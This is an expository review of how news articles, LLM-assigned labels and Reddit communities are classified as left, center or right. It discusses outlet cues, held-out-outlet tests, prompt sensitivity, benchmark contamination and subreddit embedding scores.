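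The gap is smaller when articles don't inherit their labels from their outlets. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) labeled about 180,000 articles by the party of the American politician who had tweeted them. Politicians of both parties can share articles from the same newspaper, so recognizing the newspaper doesn't settle the label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for the two parties, was 83.1% when articles from the same outlets could appear in training and test data, and 76.9% on unseen outlets. They repeated each kind of split only five times, and the true difference could be zero or about twice as large (p = 0.139). Their scores aren't comparable with those of Baly and colleagues, because their task has two classes instead of three, but their loss of 6 points is much smaller than the 43 points Baly and colleagues found.

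The left-right classifier in *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) had a macro F1 of 0.938 on data similar to its training data. Its accuracy was 75.4% on 99 articles from two outlets that were not in its training data. With so few articles, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and two outlets are too few to show how much accuracy varies between outlets.

Accuracy may vary a great deal from one source to another. *Detecting Bias in News Article Content with Machine Learning*, a student poster by Martindale, describes a model trained on articles with labels inherited from their sources. Its accuracy on individual unseen sources ranged from 5% to 97%. On a yes-or-no question, 5% is far worse than guessing. The model must have consistently given that source's articles the opposite of their inherited label, and either the model or the label could have been wrong. The poster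 also compares two models tested on about 1,600 articles that raters had labeled one by one. A model trained on roughly 20,000 articles with inherited labels matched 53.5% of the raters' left-center-right labels, and a model trained on individually labeled articles matched 64.4%. The second model learned from labels by the same raters who supplied the test labels, so not all of the 11-point difference is due to better training data.

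### Newsletter notices, dashes and "Mr."

Chun and colleagues looked for the text that identifies an article's publisher. They trained a program to name the outlet of each article in the Baly dataset, which it did with 84% accuracy. For each article, they calculated which sentence contributed most to the program's answer, deleted it, and repeated the process until the program assigned the true outlet a probability below 10%. They then grouped the deleted sentences by similarity and found about 18 recurring patterns per outlet.

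Some patterns that identify a publisher are leftovers from the web page, such as Politico's "You can unsubscribe at any time." Others come from templates. NPR articles contain "Update at" followed by a time, and USA Today articles tend to open with the name of a city in capitals. Others are stylistic, such as the double dashes in Fox News articles. Newsletter notices are easy to remove, but no one can remove all of an outlet's punctuation habits. Outlets with opposite political labels in this dataset can also share a stylistic habit. "Mr." is typical of both the New York Times and the Washington Times, so a classifier would need other evidence to tell them apart.

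The researchers then took six models they had trained to predict political labels, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to name the outlet. The models named the right outlet for 54% to 78% of articles, which should have been difficult if the frozen layers contained only political information.

BERT and a network called HAN each matched 83% of the political labels, but the outlet could be recovered for 73% of articles from BERT and only 60% from HAN. BERT had already learned general English from a huge body of text, and some of its sensitivity to style may come from that training. These results show that the models contained information about the outlet, but not that they used it to predict the political labels.

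In a more direct experiment, they inserted a sentence typical of one outlet at the start of an article whose political label differed from the outlet's, then checked whether the prediction changed. They used sentences from nine outlets, three for each label, and tried each sentence on 500 articles. An inserted sentence such as a newsletter notice has no political content, so a classifier that relies on political content should ignore it.

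The prediction often flipped, but the published rates overstate the rate for a typical cue. For each outlet, Chun and colleagues averaged only the most effective half of the complete sentences and templates, and only the most effective 5% of the stylistic expressions. Across these selected cues, the average flip rate was 62% for BERT and 57% for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. In the most extreme case, stylistic expressions from The Hill flipped BERT's prediction every time, but only about 9 of 180 expressions were counted. The most effective half of The Hill's complete sentences flipped it only 18% of the time. It would also help to know how often a random sentence from no particular outlet causes a flip. The experiment does show that one sentence with no political content can be enough to change the label of a long article.

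### Why a lower score may be a better one

Chun and colleagues then built classifiers that resist such cues by adding a sentence selector to adversarial training. The selector scores every sentence, passes only the top 40% to the label predictor, and learns to give low scores to sentences that help identify the outlet. In a stricter version, if the selected sentences still reveal the outlet with a probability of at least 80%, training pushes the model toward giving left, center and right equal probabilities.

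| Model | Accuracy | Outlet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models | 78–87% | 54–78% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.7% | not reported |
| With sentence selector | 67.6% | 45% |
| With selector, stricter version | 63.0% | 40% |

The selector reduced flip rates to between 2% and 24%, depending on the outlet and the type of cue. After adversarial training alone, stylistic cues from center outlets still flipped around 80% to 90% of predictions.

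Accuracy fell by about 15 points, but part of that drop could be an improvement that the test counts as error, because each article's label comes from its outlet. When an outlet labeled "right" publishes an article that reads as left-leaning, a model is marked correct if it recognizes the outlet and answers "right", and wrong if it classifies the article itself correctly. In the small study where two trained annotators labeled AllSides snippets, both disagreed with the outlet's label in the same way on a tenth of the set. If full articles are similar, this could explain up to 10 of the 15 points, and probably fewer, since the ordinary models don't match every outlet label either.

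The rest has at least two possible explanations. The ordinary models may have used outlet cues to correctly classify articles whose politics are too subtle for them to detect, in which case removing those cues lost nothing of value. Or the selector may have removed political sentences because they were also typical of one outlet. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their model tries to eliminate all such sentences, whether or not they are relevant to politics. Scoring both kinds of model against labels from people who never saw the outlet's name would help to distinguish these explanations. Testing on outlets excluded from training would also help, because the 63% to 68% comes from a random split and can't be compared with Baly and colleagues' 51.41%.

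### From Congress to the news, and from one dataset to twelve

Classifiers also perform worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Yan, Das and colleagues collected speeches from the US Congress, articles from the liberal site Salon and the conservative site Townhall, and pages from two political wikis, RationalWiki and Conservapedia, for *The Congressional Classification Challenge*. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen Republican text as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

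| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| The wikis | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

These are the best results from several methods, including one that specialists designed for moving between kinds of text. The scores are good on the diagonal, where the training and test text are of the same kind, and mostly poor elsewhere. The 0.92 for news is suspicious because the data include only one liberal site, Salon, and one conservative site, Townhall, so a classifier only has to tell those two sites apart.

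Yan and colleagues considered whether their methods had missed a common idea of left and right or whether none existed. They added congressional speeches to the training data for the news task. If party language meant the same thing in both places, the extra examples should have helped or at least done no harm. The speeches never helped, and once the program had labels for a tenth of the news articles, adding them made its results worse. The researchers conclude that being from Salon or Townhall is a different concept from being a Democratic or Republican speech. They are surely right, but their test can't show how much of the difference is political and how much is house style.

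Transfer from Congress to news did work on some subjects. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each topic, AUC reached 0.82 on the five topics easiest to classify within Congress, which included the economy, health care and climate change. It was 0.64 on the five hardest, which included abortion and procedural language. New phrases also tended to appear in Congress before the two sites used them, with a median lead of six days. So Congress and the sites share some partisan vocabulary, which seems to move from politicians to the press.

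Training on more varied text helps a model classify articles from new datasets, but it still does worse on them than on the datasets it trained on. Volf and Simko trained a model called POLITICS on 2,000 articles from the Baly dataset and got an F1 score of 81.3 on other articles from it, but an average of 51 on their other datasets. They then dropped two of their twelve datasets because of duplicate articles, trained the model on nine of the remaining ten at a time, and tested it on the tenth. It averaged 84.9 on the datasets it had trained on and 64.1 on the one left out. A larger model, DeBERTa, scored 75.4 and 66.2 respectively.

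Even the 64.1 may overstate how well the program detects politics, because outlets in the left-out dataset can also appear in the training data. Most of the news datasets take their labels from AllSides and cover the large American publishers, so the program had probably been trained on many of the same outlets. Volf and Simko acknowledge that their models may have learned the characteristics of outlets, and one of their results is consistent with this. Their final DeBERTa model, trained on all ten datasets, reached an F1 of 89.0 on full articles from the Baly collection but only 57.9 on Qbias, a set of AllSides texts that average 66 words. Short texts have less room for newsletter notices and house style, though they also contain less politics.

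More elaborate training has not closed the gap. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) trained RoBERTa on a large news collection using triplets and missing-word prediction, then tested whether adding two tasks, predicting an article's themes and predicting its tone, improved political classification. On AllSides articles from unseen outlets, macro F1 stayed between 34 and 39 whatever they added. Predicting themes gave the highest score, but Chatterjee and Bauer call the AllSides results exploratory because they used the test labels to choose settings. On three other collections of tweets and individual sentences, neither task helped consistently, and no improvement in the main scores was clearly larger than chance variation.

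The way the triplets were chosen may be part of the reason. The positive example only had to share the anchor's label and the negative example only had to have the opposite label, with no rule about publishers. Two articles from the same outlet could therefore serve as a matching pair, which rewards the model for recognizing outlets. The extra training halved the share of left and right articles that the model assigned to the opposite side, from 42.7% to about 21%. But the share it labeled correctly also fell slightly, from 42.2% to 39.2%, because the model mostly replaced these reversals with "center" labels.

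### When the publisher is legitimate evidence

Criticism of outlet cues can go too far. A newsletter notice expresses no political view, but it may reveal that an article comes from Townhall, and a reader who knows that is right to expect a conservative article. Word choice is harder still to classify as cue or content. Yan and colleagues note that in the debate over privatizing Social Security, the US public pension system, Democrats typically said "private accounts" and Republicans preferred "personal accounts". If an outlet's editors settle on one of these terms, it becomes house style but is still political.

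Boxell and colleagues found evidence that outlets influence what their journalists write. They applied their classifier to nine million articles from 279 American newspapers and followed journalists who changed employers. On average, a journalist's slant moved 77% of the way from the old outlet's average to the new one's. If the outlet makes this much difference to the same writer, knowing which outlet published an article helps predict its slant.

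The classifier may have been responding to the new employer's house style. That can't be the only explanation, because the journalists would then have closed the whole gap, and the data rule this out. To test the role of names, the researchers trained another version on articles in which a language model had replaced references to people, organizations, publications, places and dates with generic terms. The shift was larger with this version, so these names don't explain it. Broad topics such as sports or the environment don't explain it either, because the average slant of the topics that journalists covered hardly changed when they moved. Punctuation and phrasing could still explain part of the 77%.

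Removing the names also made the classifier agree less closely with ratings from an earlier project, in which crowd workers judged news articles without seeing the outlet. Some apparent clues to the source evidently help predict how people perceive an article even when they don't know who published it. This is the best support for keeping such text, though the anonymization also removed the names of politicians, which are plainly political content.

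Whether a program should use the publisher depends on the program's purpose. If an article comes from a rated outlet, the outlet's rating can simply be looked up, and in the Baly dataset it matches about 97% of the labels, more than any of these classifiers. A classifier is useful mainly for articles from unrated outlets and for articles that depart from their outlet's politics. For unrated outlets, the relevant accuracy figure is from a held-out-outlet test. For articles that depart from their outlet's politics, neither kind of split gives a useful figure as long as most of the test labels simply follow the outlet.

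## How large language models label news

To classify an article with a large language model, someone writes a prompt that names the labels, usually defines them, and includes the article's text. The model replies with a label. Changing the meaning of "left" takes an edit to a sentence in the prompt, whereas a trained classifier learns that meaning from its training examples and would need new examples and another round of training.

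Besides the prompt, a model draws on its training data, an enormous amount of web text that probably includes many of the articles in public test sets and plenty of commentary on the outlets that published them. In *LLMs left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) tested what a model retains about outlets by giving the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 news sites. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, where 1 would mean an identical order from left to right. GPT-4 declined to rate about two thirds of the sites, more often if a site was obscure or if Media Bias/Fact Check considers it centrist.

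Researchers can test a trained classifier on outlets that were absent from its training data to see whether it relies on recognizing the outlet. They can't run this test on a prompted model with well-known outlets, because the model has already been trained on text from outlets such as the New York Times.

### Same articles, different prompts

*The explanation makes sense* tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on full articles from the Baly dataset. The researchers left out the headline and the outlet's name and tried several prompts.

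| Prompt given to GPT-4o (2024) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-sentence definition of each label | 62% |
| Similar definitions, with the model cast as a political expert | 57% |
| Long lists of positions typical of each label, plus some outlets | 59% |
| One-sentence definitions, plus outlets listed by leaning | 68% |
| Label and explanation, then a critical review of the first answer | 51% |

Changing only the prompt's wording shifted accuracy by as much as 17 points. More guidance didn't reliably help, and the researchers suspect that long lists of positions made the model look only for those positions.

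The 68% seems odd at first because that prompt listed 66 outlets by leaning, including AlterNet and The Atlantic under left, but didn't name the publisher of the article to be labeled. The list may have made the definitions clearer. It may also have helped GPT-4o use the publisher's rating when the text revealed the publisher. The researchers also worried that the model might pick out keywords instead of analyzing the article.

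Even GPT-4o's 62% is 11 points above the best text-only BERT result in the held-out-outlet test by Baly and colleagues. That is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but the comparison favors GPT-4o because the test outlets were new to BERT and almost certainly not to GPT-4o.

Definitions also affect models more than people. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans and four models rate news articles for bias on a scale from 1 to 6. They defined political bias in three alternative ways, based on slant, coverage or framing. Switching between these definitions moved the average human rating by at most 0.19 points, but moved GPT-4o's average by up to 0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 0.40. Lengthening a definition made little difference. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring their own general idea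 of bias to the task, while models follow the wording more literally. The ratings measure how biased an article is, not which side it favors, so they can't be converted into a left-center-right accuracy figure.

### Short texts and requests for reasons

GPT-4o did much worse on the short, more recent AllSides snippets, matching 45% of the outlet labels when it returned only a label and between 41% and 43% when it also had to explain its choice. *The explanation makes sense* attributes the drop from 62% to the missing context. That can't be the whole explanation, because two trained researchers matched 90% and 82% of the outlet labels on 60 of these snippets. GPT-4o was closer to the untrained crowd workers, who matched 47%.

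Asking a model for reasons can change its label. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a one-sentence explanation of each snippet and, in a separate request, for three bullet points. The two requests produced different labels on 8 of the 60 snippets. GPT-4o labeled one article from a center outlet "right" with the short explanation and "center" with the long one. The researchers think the longer reasoning may have changed the answer. But in the detailed request, they also told the model to focus on the strongest indicators, and included the publication's typical political bias in the list of examples. Some of the eight changes could also be ordinary variation between runs, which these models show even at settings meant to prevent it.

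### When the prompt names the source

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) gave GPT-4o different pieces of information about AllSides articles and compared its answers with the reference labels.

| Information given to GPT-4o (2024) | Accuracy on AllSides articles |
|---|---|
| Headline only | 50% |
| Headline and source name | 74% |
| Source name only | 88% |

Adding the headline to the source name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 14 points. The reference label nearly always follows the outlet, so the best strategy is to ignore the headline, even though extra text should help in a test of political reading. The 88% accuracy figure therefore measures how well GPT-4o reproduces AllSides' outlet ratings from its training, and provides very little evidence of whether the model can judge an article.

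GPT-4o did better with headlines from Ad Fontes, whose analysts rate articles one by one. It matched 69% of those labels from the headline alone. This may be because labels based on reading an article are easier to recover from its words. Another possible reason is that Haroon and colleagues counted every score between −14 and +14 on the 84-point Ad Fontes scale as neutral, which left only clearly slanted articles in the other two classes.

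Haroon and colleagues' tests on YouTube videos show how naming the source changes individual labels. GPT-4o labeled the title "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" liberal, but switched to conservative when told that the video came from Newsmax, a conservative channel. They consider the second label consistent with the video, but GPT-4o was given only the title and the channel, so the channel's name must have caused the switch. A title about Trump's political future went from neutral to liberal when the prompt mentioned CNN. For political videos from channels that aren't news organizations, naming the channel changed few labels, probably because GPT-4o had little information about those channels. Naming the source therefore helps least for channels without published ratings.

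People's names in the text can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences in six languages and asked models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person named. The answers often depended on the name. Replacing real politicians' names with plausible fictional ones made the answers more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

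### Newer models and too many "center" labels

In a study that appeared in January 2026, Kennedy and colleagues gave nine models the headlines and text of 12,000 articles from the Baly dataset. The table shows the results for each model, compared with the 33% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Model | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 47.5% |
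| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | about 47% (from its kappa of 0.205) |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 40.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2025 | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 37.3% |
| Phi 4 mini | 2025 | 35.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2025 | 33.5% |

All of these scores are below the 62% that the older GPT-4o reached on articles from the same dataset. The two studies used different prompts and samples, and prompts alone can account for a gap this size, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had a macro F1 of 50.1 on AllSides articles in the June 2026 study by Chatterjee, higher than the 46.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the test by Kennedy and colleagues. Scores from different studies can't be used to rank these models, even when the labels come from the same company.

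Published left-center-right scores don't show what the best current models can do. They seem to cover no models released after 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

Kennedy and colleagues found that most of the models answered "center" too often, which they call center-collapse. The commercial models did this most, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 used "left" and "right" more readily than the others. The researchers tentatively suggest that safety training pushes models toward cautious, centrist answers. They also suggest that Grok 4 writes the most partisan summaries because its developer restrains it less. But when labeling articles, Grok 4 leaned toward "center" more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did, so caution from safety training is unlikely to be the main reason for the pattern in labeling.

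Some of the models' extra "center" labels may not be errors, since the two trained researchers also used "center" more often than the outlet labels implied. But the researchers still matched most of the outlet labels, so this can explain only part of the models' surplus.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines language models as annotators for social science, warns that overall accuracy and macro F1 can conceal a model's characteristic errors, and that these errors differ from ordinary disagreement between human annotators. A confusion matrix would show whether a model assigns the label "center" too often.

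### Model labels as research data

Researchers often want political labels as data for some other question. Chatterjee studied how far an article's tone toward a topic shifts its label, and whether this depends on who or what assigns the label. Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, first scored each article's sentiment toward its topics from −1 to +1. Chatterjee then compared four sets of labels for 9,830 articles, using the same sentiment scores each time. One set came from AllSides and three came from models, including a GPT-4o-mini that had been fine-tuned (trained further) for this task.

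Labels were coded 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right. The table shows the estimated shift to the right when sentiment toward Donald Trump rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile, among 1,424 articles tagged with both Trump and politics.

| Source of the labels | Macro F1 | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | (reference) | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.1 | 0.255 |
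| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.6 | 0.316 |

Across topics, Chatterjee found that models without extra training inflated such effects two- to threefold. The AllSides estimate in this example is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.27. All four sets of labels agreed on the direction of the effect for six topics, including Trump, Hillary Clinton and health care. For the topic "White House", however, the effect in Llama's labels was statistically significant but in the opposite direction from the others.

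Chatterjee treats the AllSides labels as expert judgments of individual articles. If they are, the models respond to tone more strongly than people do. If most of the labels were instead copied from outlets, this gap could come from the labels themselves. A copied label stays the same whether that day's article praises Trump or attacks him, so it can reflect tone only through differences between outlets. People who judged each article separately might show a larger effect too. Fine-tuning on copied labels would then shrink the effect because it teaches the model to reproduce them. Llama's figure is also questionable because the same model supplied both the sentiment scores and the labels. Chatterjee's practical conclusion still holds that on clearly partisan topics, model labels can show the direction of an effect, but its size isn't reliable.

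### What agreement between models shows

Many studies run several models and report how often their labels agree. High agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but as with human raters, it doesn't show that the labels are valid.

Higher agreement among models can go with a less accurate majority vote. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question about an article correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If they always err on the same articles, they agree perfectly, but the vote is correct only 70% of the time.

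Models from different companies share mistakes. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of news sites from the web address alone. The average rank correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and human experts. Five of the nine, enough to decide a majority vote, mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

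Bias ratings show the same pattern as credibility ratings. In the experiment by Wessel and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings of individual articles correlated with Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Part of that gap must come from noise in the human ratings, since most articles had only one human rater per definition. Kennedy and colleagues found that the commercial models, apart from DeepSeek, largely agreed with each other on left, center and right, but none matched half of the reference labels.

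One remedy is to choose models with different political leanings. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) rechecked its partisanship scores with four more models, from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, chosen partly for their political variety. This is much better than rerunning similar models, but the available models may not differ much politically. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models emphasize when they write about controversial issues, and placed all eight on the libertarian left, including Grok 4 and several models released in 2026. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which also combined models to get a range of views, acknowledges that studies disagree about whether Grok leans right. A model's leaning when it writes may not affect how it labels text, but a shared leaning is a reason not to treat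 agreement between models as independent confirmation.

Human coders are a better check than agreement among models. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of French headlines, used a majority vote of three models but also relied on human coders who worked blind because, as it notes, voting removes random disagreement but not shared bias. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each matched an expert's labels more than 97% of the time on 99 articles. These were easy cases because the articles came from two outlets with well-known positions and there was no center class. Weakly political articles are harder to label. When *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had three models label Guardian articles, two labeled a photo essay about the border between Finland and Russia "center" and one labeled it "right".

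### Articles the model may have seen before

If a model's training data included the test articles, a problem called benchmark contamination, its score can overstate how well it will label new ones. Researchers released the Baly dataset in 2020, when its articles had been online for up to eight years. A model may have been trained on an article together with its publisher's name, or on the dataset itself with the labels attached. In either case, it could return the reference label without assessing the article's politics.

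It is hard to know how much this has inflated the published scores. Models are unlikely to have memorized the labels wholesale, since a model that had would have scored far above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48%. Weaker traces, such as a rough association between an article and its publisher, could still have added some points.

Testing a model on articles newer than the model makes it less likely that the result reflects what the model already knew. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected articles from 300 websites. For 60 of the sites, every article was newer than the models under test, and 30 of those sites didn't exist when the models came out. The researchers also checked that Llama 3.3 couldn't name the 60 sites from the text of their articles, since a new article from an old outlet still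 has the outlet's house style. An earlier method that relies heavily on a model's existing knowledge made most of its errors on the 30 new sites, though they were only a tenth of the collection. The task was to rate factual reliability, but a left-center-right test could use the same design, with new articles for each generation of models.

### The case for prompting

Prompted models need very few labeled examples. On Ad Fontes headlines, GPT-4o scored 69% with none, while RoBERTa scored 35% after training on a set of about 33,000 articles. On AllSides headlines, RoBERTa scored 52% and GPT-4o 50%. Haroon and colleagues also had an expert label 561 YouTube videos, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 79% of them. One expert is a weak standard, but this figure doesn't depend on giving each video its outlet's label.

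Following instructions literally can also be an advantage, because a researcher who wants to measure slant in wording, but not in an outlet's choice of stories, can specify that in the prompt. Wessel and colleagues recommend trying at least two definitions and reporting how much the results change.

Researchers can also prompt a language model to make distinctions that a simpler classifier misses. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) looked for bias toward political parties in a Welsh news site. In a sentence such as "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", the harsh language comes from the party Plaid Cymru and isn't aimed at it. A dedicated sentiment model couldn't reliably distinguish criticism by a party from criticism of it, so the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each passage, the model first gave a one-sentence reason, then indicated whether the bias was about the party and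 how positive or negative it was. Putting the reason first improved the labels, according to the study. But GPT-4o's accuracy on YouTube titles fell from 64% to 62% when Haroon and colleagues told it to reason step by step.

The reason a model gives for a label may leave out what produced the label. For example, GPT-4o could cite the Newsmax video's title as its reason for calling the video conservative, even though it answered "liberal" when given only the title. Still, a stated reason gives a reader something to check against the article, which a bare "left" or "right" does not, and the reader can reject the label if the reason doesn't fit.

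## What it means to call a subreddit left or right

Social media posts can also inherit political labels, usually from the community where they appear. On Reddit, a discussion site, these communities are topic forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators. A subreddit's political label may describe its rules, its members or the links they post, and these can differ politically, as they do for r/politics, Reddit's largest political subreddit.

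### Communities that declare a side

The simplest method is to choose communities whose names or rules commit them to a side. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, did this for the 2016 US presidential election. Under its rules, r/The_Donald was for Trump supporters only, and dissenters would be removed. r/hillaryclinton and r/HillaryForAmerica existed to support Hillary Clinton's campaign and banned campaigning for anyone else.

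Labels based on a subreddit's stated politics are easy to check, and moderators have a reason to keep those statements accurate. But few subreddits declare a side, and names can be misleading. For example, people of any politics might visit r/AskALiberal to ask a liberal a question.

### Communities that share members

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, placed 10,006 subreddits on a left-right axis using only the record of who commented where, not the text of the comments. The record covered 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018.

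They began with an embedding that gives each community a list of 150 numbers. They adapted word2vec, a program that normally gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, by replacing words with communities and contexts with users. Every comment supplies one pair, a user and a community. Training adjusts the numbers so that real pairs match well and random pairs match badly. Two communities end up with similar lists if similar people comment in both, even if they share no members. For example, r/trucks and r/golf could end up with fairly similar lists because both share many members with r/AskMen.

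To find the political axis, Waller and Anderson took two communities that differ mainly in party, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtracted the list for r/democrats from the list for r/Conservative, which gave a direction running from left to right. Any two communities also differ in ways that have nothing to do with party, so they used a program to find nine more pairs of closely related communities separated by nearly the same difference, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters. The axis is the average of all ten differences.

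A community's score is then, apart from a constant scaling factor,

score = (1/10) Σ (c · Bᵢ − c · Aᵢ)

where c is the community's list, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the lists for the left and right communities in pair i. The product of two lists measures how similar the two memberships are. A community with an average similarity of 0.5 to the right-hand communities and 0.2 to the left-hand ones scores 0.3, on the right. Finally, Waller and Anderson expressed each score as a number of standard deviations from the mean of all 10,006 communities. They called anything within one standard deviation "center", from one to two "leaning", and beyond two "left wing" or "right wing".

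"Center" on this scale therefore means typical of Reddit, including its gaming and hobby forums, and may differ from the center of American politics. A community can also score as left-wing without discussing politics. A forum for lesbian gamers scores −2.2 because its members resemble those of left-wing communities. Waller and Anderson measured how political a community is with a second score, calculated from the sums of the paired lists instead of their differences. The gaming forum scores below average on it.

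Two checks of the left-right score gave very different results. Among 50 communities whose descriptions declare a side, the score correlates with the declared side at 0.92. That was an easy test, because the axis starts from two communities that also declare a side. For city subreddits, the score's correlation with the Republican margin in the 2016 election was only about 0.4, so it accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in that margin. The weaker result may not be due to a flaw in the method, since a city's Reddit users aren't a cross-section of its voters. Communities with younger members tend to be further right on Reddit, whereas most young Americans who voted chose Clinton.

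A subreddit's score also depends on the starting pair. When Waller and Anderson started from r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald instead, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.55. They explain that Trump's supporters behaved differently online from the traditional Republican base. Researchers should therefore use different axes to measure conservatism and support for Trump, and the two axes would sometimes give the same subreddit different labels.

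### Communities judged by their links

A third method averages the outlet labels of all the news links in a subreddit. It suits r/politics, where every post must be a headline and link from an approved news organization. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) applied Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to 50,000 r/politics posts from 2022 and 2023, and surveyed 218 active members about their own politics. It classified 74.4% of the rated links as liberal, compared with 58.6% of the surveyed members.

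Only 59.1% of the posts linked to a rated outlet. The liberal share of all 50,000 would be 44% if none of the unrated links were liberal and 85% if all of them were. It would match the liberal share of the members if about 36% of the unrated links were liberal. The unrated outlets would then be very different from the rated ones, which is possible but seems unlikely.

Sampling error in the survey is about 6.5 percentage points either way, too little to explain a gap of 16 points. The bigger uncertainty is whether the members surveyed are typical of r/politics. They came from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and they had to call themselves active in the subreddit and pass a quiz about it.

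If the gap is real, one reason may be that people keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Zhao and colleagues asked 58 members of twelve political subreddits how likely they were to share their views on particular topics. Members said they were likely to do so in 47.2% of cases where they thought most of the subreddit agreed with them, but in 27.9% of cases where they didn't think so. Other possible reasons are that a few prolific posters may supply many of the links, and that everyone has to choose from the approved outlets, whatever their politics.

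Other measurements of r/politics produce still different results. Xia, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated or Segregated?*, list its score from Waller and Anderson's method as −1 on a scale from −2 to 2. De Francisci Morales and colleagues found 31,218 people who commented there in 2016 and had also posted in the Trump or Clinton communities. They classified 87% of these people as Trump supporters, mainly because r/The_Donald was much larger than the Clinton subreddits.

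| What the label describes | Result for r/politics |
|---|---|
| Name and rules | No declared side |
| Shared membership, 2005–2018 | Leaning left |
| Survey of active members | 58.6% liberal |
| Rated links, 2022–2023 | 74.4% liberal |
| Commenters from the Trump and Clinton communities, 2016 | 87% Trump supporters |

These results are compatible because they describe different people, links and years. De Francisci Morales and colleagues state that the people they labeled aren't representative of r/politics. But a classifier trained on posts labeled "left" because they appeared in r/politics would learn from whichever of these definitions its developers used.

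### From a community to its members

Many studies go on to label people by the communities they post in. This is fairly safe when a community admits only one side, but even then some people post on both sides. De Francisci Morales and colleagues found 3,702 people who had posted in both the Trump and the Clinton communities. They were 2.9% of everyone who posted in either, but because the Clinton communities were small, they were 27% of those who posted there.

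The researchers assigned each user who had commented on both sides to the one where their comments had the higher average score (upvotes minus downvotes), and dropped the 5% who were tied. This rule is sensible because a Trump supporter who argues with Clinton supporters in their forum will probably get downvoted. But it may favor r/The_Donald, where far more people could see and vote on a popular comment.

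They then looked at who replied to whom in r/politics. If users had replied without regard to politics, 66% of Clinton supporters' replies would have gone to Trump supporters, because Trump supporters received that share of all replies. The actual figure was 72%. For Trump supporters replying to Clinton supporters, the expected figure was 34% and the actual one 38%. Both groups therefore replied to the other side more than expected by chance, although these replies were slightly more negative in tone than replies within each group. Random labeling errors would move the figures closer to those expected by chance, so they are unlikely to have created this pattern.

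Xia and colleagues used a more general method that doesn't require communities to declare a side. They gave each comment in a political subreddit that subreddit's score, on the same scale from −2 to 2, and averaged these scores for each person. They classified people with a negative average as Democrats and people with a positive average as Republicans. To exclude trolling and attacks, they counted only comments with a vote score of zero or higher.

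That filter can't remove every misleading comment. A conservative who writes well-received comments in r/politics still moves toward the Democratic label with each one. The scores can also give a few comments a lot of weight. Suppose someone writes seven comments in r/politics, which scores −1, and three in r/guns, which scores 2. The average is (−7 + 6) ÷ 10 = −0.1, so the person's label is Democrat. If one of the r/politics comments had been in r/guns instead, the average would be 0.2 and the label would be Republican.

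The Christianity and Catholicism subreddits are also on the list, both with scores of 2. Someone who discusses only scripture there would be labeled a strongly partisan Republican. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a subreddit's score reflects only the average leaning of its users, and that people may not always stay within their own party's communities.

*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) used the embedding to place users on the axis directly, without averaging. Users who comment in similar subreddits get similar positions, so the score still depends on where people comment, not on what they write.

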